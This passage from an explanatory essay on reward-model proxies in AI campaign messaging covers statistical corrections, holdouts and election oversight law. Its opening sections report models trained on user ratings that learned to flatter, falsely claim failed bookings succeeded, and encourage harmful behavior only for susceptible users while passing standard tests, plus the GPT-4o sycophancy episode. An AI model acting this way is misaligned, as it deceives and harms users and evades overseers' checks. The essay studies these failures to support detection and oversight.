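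In one setting, users asked about political topics. The model already tended to agree with them, and training made it agree strongly with even extreme views. In another, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Before training, the model usually admitted the error and got poor ratings. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded, which users couldn't check.

The most worrying result involved simulated users who asked for help with problems such as drug use. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but some approved when the model encouraged the harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were of this second kind, the model learned to identify them from their descriptions and encouraged only them. Giving everyone harmful advice would lose far more approval from the 98% than it gained from the 2%, but a model that can tell users apart can avoid that loss.

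Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. At that same 2% rate, the trained model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

The remedies worked unevenly, as they did for Wei and colleagues. Adding safety examples barely reduced the harmful behavior in the advice setting, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. In the booking setting, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

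Williams and colleagues used simulated users and wrote the instructions that made them reward bad behavior, so their experiments show what a model can learn if some people respond this way, not how many people do. The proxy diverged from the truth and from the users' interests, but the experiments did not involve votes. A campaign bot trained the same way might tell one voter that the candidate wants stricter gun laws and another that she opposes them. Both answers would earn a thumbs-up, and both might win a vote, unless the voters found out that the bot had told them different things.

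Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI finished the release on April 25, saw by April 27 that the model was misbehaving, and began restoring the old version the next day.

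The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment that these changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. The episode is therefore good evidence that training on user feedback can contribute to flattery at a large scale, but it can't show how much of the problem the ratings caused.

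The proxy still tracked what users approved of in the short term, but it no longer tracked honesty or, in OpenAI's judgment, what was good for users. In an A/B test before the release, a small number of users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured flattery. Some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

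## Ways to detect and limit the divergence

A campaign can avoid repeating OpenAI's mistake with the flattering update by deciding beforehand what it will measure besides the score and which results would make it stop.

### Correcting scores before using them

The easiest correction is shrinkage, which multiplies an ad's lead by the reliability of the test, as in the earlier calculation of the winner's error. But reliability depends on how much ads really differ, and a campaign can't estimate that from one small test, so it has to use an estimate from past tests.

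Its forecast depends heavily on which past tests it uses. Suppose an ad beats the average by 2 points in a test with a standard error of 1.1 points. If true effects vary as much as they did in the 2018 downballot races, where the standard deviation was 1.4 points, the ad's real lead is probably about 1.2 points. The estimate falls to 0.3 points with the 2020 downballot standard deviation of 0.5, and to 0.1 points with the 2020 presidential one of 0.3.

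A company that has run many tests can use their results to learn how much to shrink its estimates. Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, randomly divided each of 226 Facebook News Feed tests into two parts and trained a model to predict the result in one part from the results in the other. Random error in one part doesn't recur in the other, so the model learned to discount it. Its mean squared error was 44% lower than that of the raw estimates. Most of the gain came from using several metrics at once. A campaign could use an ad's effect on opinions of the candidate to improve its estimate of the ad's effect on vote choice.

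Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, propose shrinking large effects less than small ones, in case a few treatments really are exceptional. The corrected estimate is

raw estimate × v / (v + s²),

where s is the standard error and v is the assumed variance of true effects. Ordinary shrinkage sets v to τ, the variance in past experiments. The hybrid method sets it to (raw estimate² + τ)/4. If τ is 0.25 and s is 1, ordinary shrinkage turns a lead of 2 points into 0.4 and a lead of 8 points into 1.6. The hybrid method turns them into 1.0 and 7.5.

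The researchers, who work at Meta, tested both methods on 167 experiments that the company had repeated with fresh samples. Ordinary shrinkage reduced the average gap between the first estimate and the repeat by 12%, and the hybrid reduced it by 21%. The repeats contain noise that no method can predict, so the estimates of the true effects probably improved by more than these figures. But the hybrid may suit campaigns less well, because the true effects of campaign ads rarely lie far from the average. A lead of 8 points is more likely to come from a faulty survey or reward model than from an exceptional ad.

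A campaign can also take the ad that did best in a test and retest it on new people. Luck in the first sample doesn't carry over, so the new estimate needs no correction for choosing the ad with the highest result. Suppose ad A truly gains 1.0 point and ad B gains 0.6, but a test shows 1.1 for A and 1.8 for B. The campaign picks B, expects 1.2 points more than B will deliver, and loses 0.4 points by not running A. Retesting only B would correct the forecast but wouldn't show that A is better, so retesting the top few ads is worthwhile.

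According to *Valuing Winners*, no correction is best for every purpose. In its simulations, the raw scores from the full sample were best for choosing a winner. Choosing with one part of the data and estimating with another gave better forecasts of the winner's performance when the options were similar. Corrections can also add so much noise that a campaign with a proven ad can no longer tell whether a new one is worth switching to.

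If a campaign retests an ad until it passes and counts only the passes, the original bias returns, as Mudd and colleagues point out. Retesting with the same kind of survey also can't bring the score closer to votes, because even a perfect retest would only find the same survey effect again. To simulate Senate campaigns, Hewitt and colleagues divided survey effects by about 100, according to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, so an effect of 1.5 points in a survey became 0.015 points in the field.

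### Blending a precise proxy with a noisy outcome

Sometimes an operator can measure the outcome it cares about in the same test as the proxy, but with too much noise to rely on it alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes scoring each test by a weighted average:

score = a × (effect on proxy) + (1 − a) × (effect on outcome).

The operator launches the change if this score is more than z standard errors above zero. The best weights are approximately proportional to

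(Σ + (1 + z²) × 2Ω/n)⁻¹ Γ,

rescaled to add up to 1. Σ holds the variances and covariance of the true effects across past experiments, Ω holds the same quantities for individual people's measurements, and n is the number of people per group. Γ holds the covariance of each metric's true effects with those on the outcome. As n grows, the noise term shrinks toward zero and the weight moves to the outcome.

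In Chou's main simulation, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the proxy and 0.1 on the outcome, with a correlation of 0.8. Individual measurements have variances of 25 and 16 and a covariance of 8, and z is 1.645. The formula then gives these weights:

| People per group | Weight on proxy | Weight on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 7% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 89% |

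Suppose a test finds that a change raised the proxy by 0.5 and lowered the outcome by 0.1. With 1,000 people per group, the weighted score is 0.46, about 2.1 standard errors above zero, and the operator launches the change. With 20,000 per group, the same estimates give a score of −0.03, and the operator doesn't launch it. The percentage weights somewhat overstate the outcome's influence because the proxy's true effects vary ten times as much. Even with 11% of the weight, the proxy contributes slightly more variation to the score than the outcome does.

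In the simulations, larger tests generally made an operator that looked only at the proxy more likely to approve a change that had no effect on the outcome, because they detected the change's effect on the proxy more reliably. With the blended score, larger tests made this mistake less likely.

Chou applied the method to 15 Netflix tests in which clicks were the proxy and plays were the outcome. Clicks got 52% of the weight with about 5 million people per group, and about 10% with 25 million. The blend had the highest expected return at every group size, but that result comes from the same model that set the weights, so it isn't an independent test.

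Votes arrive after the test, so a campaign can't use them as the outcome. It could instead combine clicks with stated vote intention, or combine a same-day survey with one taken three weeks later. This would keep clicks from determining the results of large tests, but the combined score would, at best, track votes as closely as the survey answers do.

### Stopping an optimizer in time

Once training begins, the usual safeguard is a penalty for moving far from the starting model, but this hardly discourages rare, hugely overrated messages. Reading the highest-scoring messages is a good way to find them. A check of 300 random drafts would probably have missed the overrated phrase in the earlier example. But among 10,000 drafts, the ten or so that contain it would almost certainly all be in the 20 highest-scoring.

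The campaign also needs a separate measure to decide when to stop training. It could save five versions of the model during training and randomly assign people to read messages from one of them. Detecting a 1-point difference between two versions takes about 6,300 people per version, so comparing all five would cost about $47,000 at $1.50 per interview. The campaign would keep the version that persuaded people most, even if a later one had a higher score from the reward model.

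The staff must keep this measure out of training. Each time they use it to choose a version, they also select for its errors, so they should reserve another group of people for a final check. For the same reason, the judge used to penalize manipulative strategies should be different from the one that later counts them.

Both the reward and the stopping measure may miss important effects, such as the response of the opponent's supporters. Suppose an attack ad wins 1% of 60,000 undecided voters, a gain of 600 votes. It also reaches 150,000 of the opponent's supporters and angers them, raising their turnout by half a percentage point and giving the opponent 750 votes. If the campaign surveys only undecided voters, the optimizer would count the ad as a success. The campaign could survey the opponent's supporters too, although people predict their own turnout poorly. It should also track unsubscribes,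 complaints and the accuracy of its claims, and set a limit for each before training starts.

### Checking what happened afterwards

Follow-up surveys show whether an early gain lasts. The campaign can survey each person once, after a randomly assigned delay of one, seven or 21 days from seeing a message. That way, an earlier survey can't influence their answers, and nobody has to return for a second one. If the effect is 2 points after a day and 0.2 after three weeks, the campaign should stop choosing messages by their one-day scores.

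A holdout measures the effect of the whole program instead of one message. Before sending any texts, the campaign randomly chooses part of its list and tells every vendor not to contact those people. It should assign whole households, because people who live together talk about the messages they get. After the election, it uses the voter file to compare turnout in the two groups. It must count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who never open a text.

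Suppose a campaign has a list of 500,000 people, holds out 10%, and expects turnout of about 50%. The difference in turnout between the two groups has a standard error of 0.24 points, so the campaign has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.7 points. If the program raises turnout by 0.3 points, 150 fewer people will vote because of the holdout, and the campaign will probably not detect the effect. But if a party runs the same design in 20 such campaigns and pools the results, it can detect an average effect of about 0.15 points. The party therefore has more reason than any one candidate to use holdouts. Kalla and Broockman had a similar partner in Working America, an affiliate of the AFL-CIO labor federation, which ran nine experiments with them over two years.

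To detect drift, the campaign needs a third random group that gets unoptimized messages. Suppose the optimizer predicts in July that its messages will do 1 point better than these, and a survey finds a gain of 0.8 points. In October it predicts 2.5 points and the survey finds 0.7. The measured gain has fallen from 80% to 28% of the predicted gain, so the later rounds of optimization have mostly raised the score rather than the measured gain. Each of these estimates needs a margin of error, or the campaign may mistake noise for drift.

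Precinct results can reveal only large errors in an optimizer's predictions, and only if the campaign assigned messages to areas at random. The Florida experiment had a standard error of 0.85 points. A result near zero in a test of that size would rule out a predicted gain of 4 points, but not a gain of 1 point. Without random assignment, even a large gap between areas may mean only that the campaign advertised where its candidate was already gaining.

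Companies tend to end tests early when the results look very good or very bad, as Sigerson and colleagues note, so their long-term data include few dramatic effects. A party that follows up only its favorite programs will have the same gap, so it should choose some programs for follow-up at random.

### Re-estimating the link between proxy and outcome

After enough experiments, an operator can check whether the messages that raise the proxy most also raise the outcome most. A simple plot of one set of estimates against the other can mislead because of the shared noise described earlier. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, express the problem this way:

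covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of the noise.

Noise in the estimated effects can even make a harmful proxy look useful. Suppose clickbait raises clicks but lowers support, so that the true effects on the two metrics have a covariance of −0.3. People who click more also tend to be more supportive, which gives the noise a covariance of 1.0. The estimated effects then have a covariance of 0.7. In placebo tests with shuffled treatment labels, the covariance would still be 1.0, because it comes from noise alone.

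The operator can remove the false relation by randomly dividing each experiment's participants in half, then estimating the effect on clicks from one half and the effect on support from the other. The noise in the two estimates is independent, so across many experiments their covariance averages −0.3, the covariance of the true effects. In split placebo tests the covariance averages zero, so the operator can use these tests to check its calculation.

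The method needs many experiments. If true effects have a variance of 1 on each metric and the noise has a variance of 2, the operator needs about 2,200 experiments for an 80% chance of detecting the negative relation from a single split. Subtracting a good estimate of the noise covariance, as Bibaut and colleagues also propose, reduces this to about 830. A large platform could run that many. A testing company with hundreds of ads in its archive might have enough for clicks and survey answers, but nobody has nearly enough experiments that measured votes.

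Researchers at Netflix plotted a short-term metric against a long-term one in 96 comparisons. The slope was about 50% steeper when they used 1 million people from each experiment than when they used 15 million, for the same treatments. Subtracting the noise typically removed about 63% of the error in the covariance.

An operator can also compare decision rules directly, without working out how the metrics are related, by applying each rule to one part of each experiment's data and measuring the result of its choice in another part. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) used a form of this cross-validation on 123 past Netflix tests. It estimated that a new rule would raise total gains in the company's main metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

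### Proxies that fail in particular groups

A proxy that is right on average can still be wrong for some voters. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) proposes a score that combines how closely a proxy's effects correlate with long-term effects, how often the two have the same sign, and a fragility rate. The fragility rate is the share of groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the long-term outcome for the whole population. It was 13% for the best proxy in online advertising data and 68% for the best proxy in data from a video app.

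These rates are hard to interpret because estimates from small groups can have the wrong sign by chance. Suppose an ad raises the proxy by 1 point in every group, and each group's estimate has a standard error of 2 points. About 31% of the groups will appear fragile, even though the ad works equally well in all of them. *PROXIMA* does not correct for this.

This definition of a fragile proxy also creates a problem for campaigns. If an ad gains votes overall but loses them among older voters, a proxy that correctly shows the loss counts as fragile because it disagrees with the overall result. A campaign should compare the proxy with the outcome in the same group.

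The evidence that the score leads to better decisions is very weak. Amudala created 80 simulated tests from two public datasets, and the chosen proxies led to the right launch decision in 98% of them on average. But the long-term effect was positive in all 50 advertising tests and in 29 of the 30 video tests, so a company that launched everything would have done equally well. Choosing proxies by simple correlation also gave the same results as choosing them by the score. Checking results by group is still worthwhile, but these tests can't show that *PROXIMA* is a good way to do it.

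### Why honesty needs its own measure

All these checks help the campaign, because an optimizer gets better at winning votes when its score tracks them more closely. The public also has an interest in whether the messages are true, and even a perfect measure of votes would reward a false claim that nobody corrects before election day. Hackenburg and colleagues found a conflict between persuasion and accuracy, which a better measure of persuasion would not have removed.

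An accuracy audit should report the number of inaccurate claims as well as their share. When the facts prompt led the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to make more claims, the inaccurate share less than doubled, but the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rose from about two to more than nine.

The auditor should draw the sample from messages that voters actually received, not from examples the campaign supplies. If about 20% of claims are false, an auditor who checks 700 unrelated claims can estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points. The auditor should also compare the messages the system sent to different people, to catch contradictory promises.

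### What an overseer could request

An election authority or outside auditor could learn most of this from four records. The table compares them with the documentation requirements in the EU's AI Act and with US federal election law.

| Record | What it would show | EU AI Act | US federal election law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward definition | What raises the score, and whether false claims lower it | Developers must document what the system optimizes for | Not required |
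| Training logs | Whether other measures got worse as the score rose | Partly: training methods and test logs | Not required |
| Holdout results | Effects on real behavior, including failures | Not specifically required | Not required |
| Claim-accuracy audit | How many false claims voters received | Not specifically required | Not required |

The AI Act classes systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, but exempts campaign tools whose output voters don't encounter directly. A chatbot that texts voters would generally be covered, while software that only plans a campaign's logistics would not. Regulators can request a high-risk system's documentation, but the public has no general right to see it. The Act also requires high-risk systems to perform their task accurately, which for a persuasion optimizer could mean predicting opinion change. These duties were originally due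 to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

Two other EU laws cover part of the gap. The political advertising rules that led Google and Meta to stop selling such ads require a notice identifying who paid. Advertisers that use personal data to target people online must also keep records of their methods and disclose whether they used AI to target or deliver the ad. The Digital Services Act lets regulators make the largest platforms explain how they design and test their algorithms. Neither law requires a campaign to run a holdout or check its claims.

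US federal law requires campaigns to report their spending and identify themselves in many of their ads. Many states also restrict deceptive AI-made election media or require labels on it. Voters can learn from a label that a message came from AI, but not what the developers rewarded the AI for doing. Penalties for inaccurate claims would be hard to defend under the First Amendment, and a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements in 2016. Requiring disclosure of an audit would be less restrictive than a ban, but campaigns would probably challenge that too.

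Campaigns also have a legitimate reason to keep these records from their opponents before an election. An overseer could receive them in confidence during the race and publish them afterwards. It should ask campaigns to register their holdout groups before the first message goes out, because otherwise campaigns could report only the experiments that turned out well.
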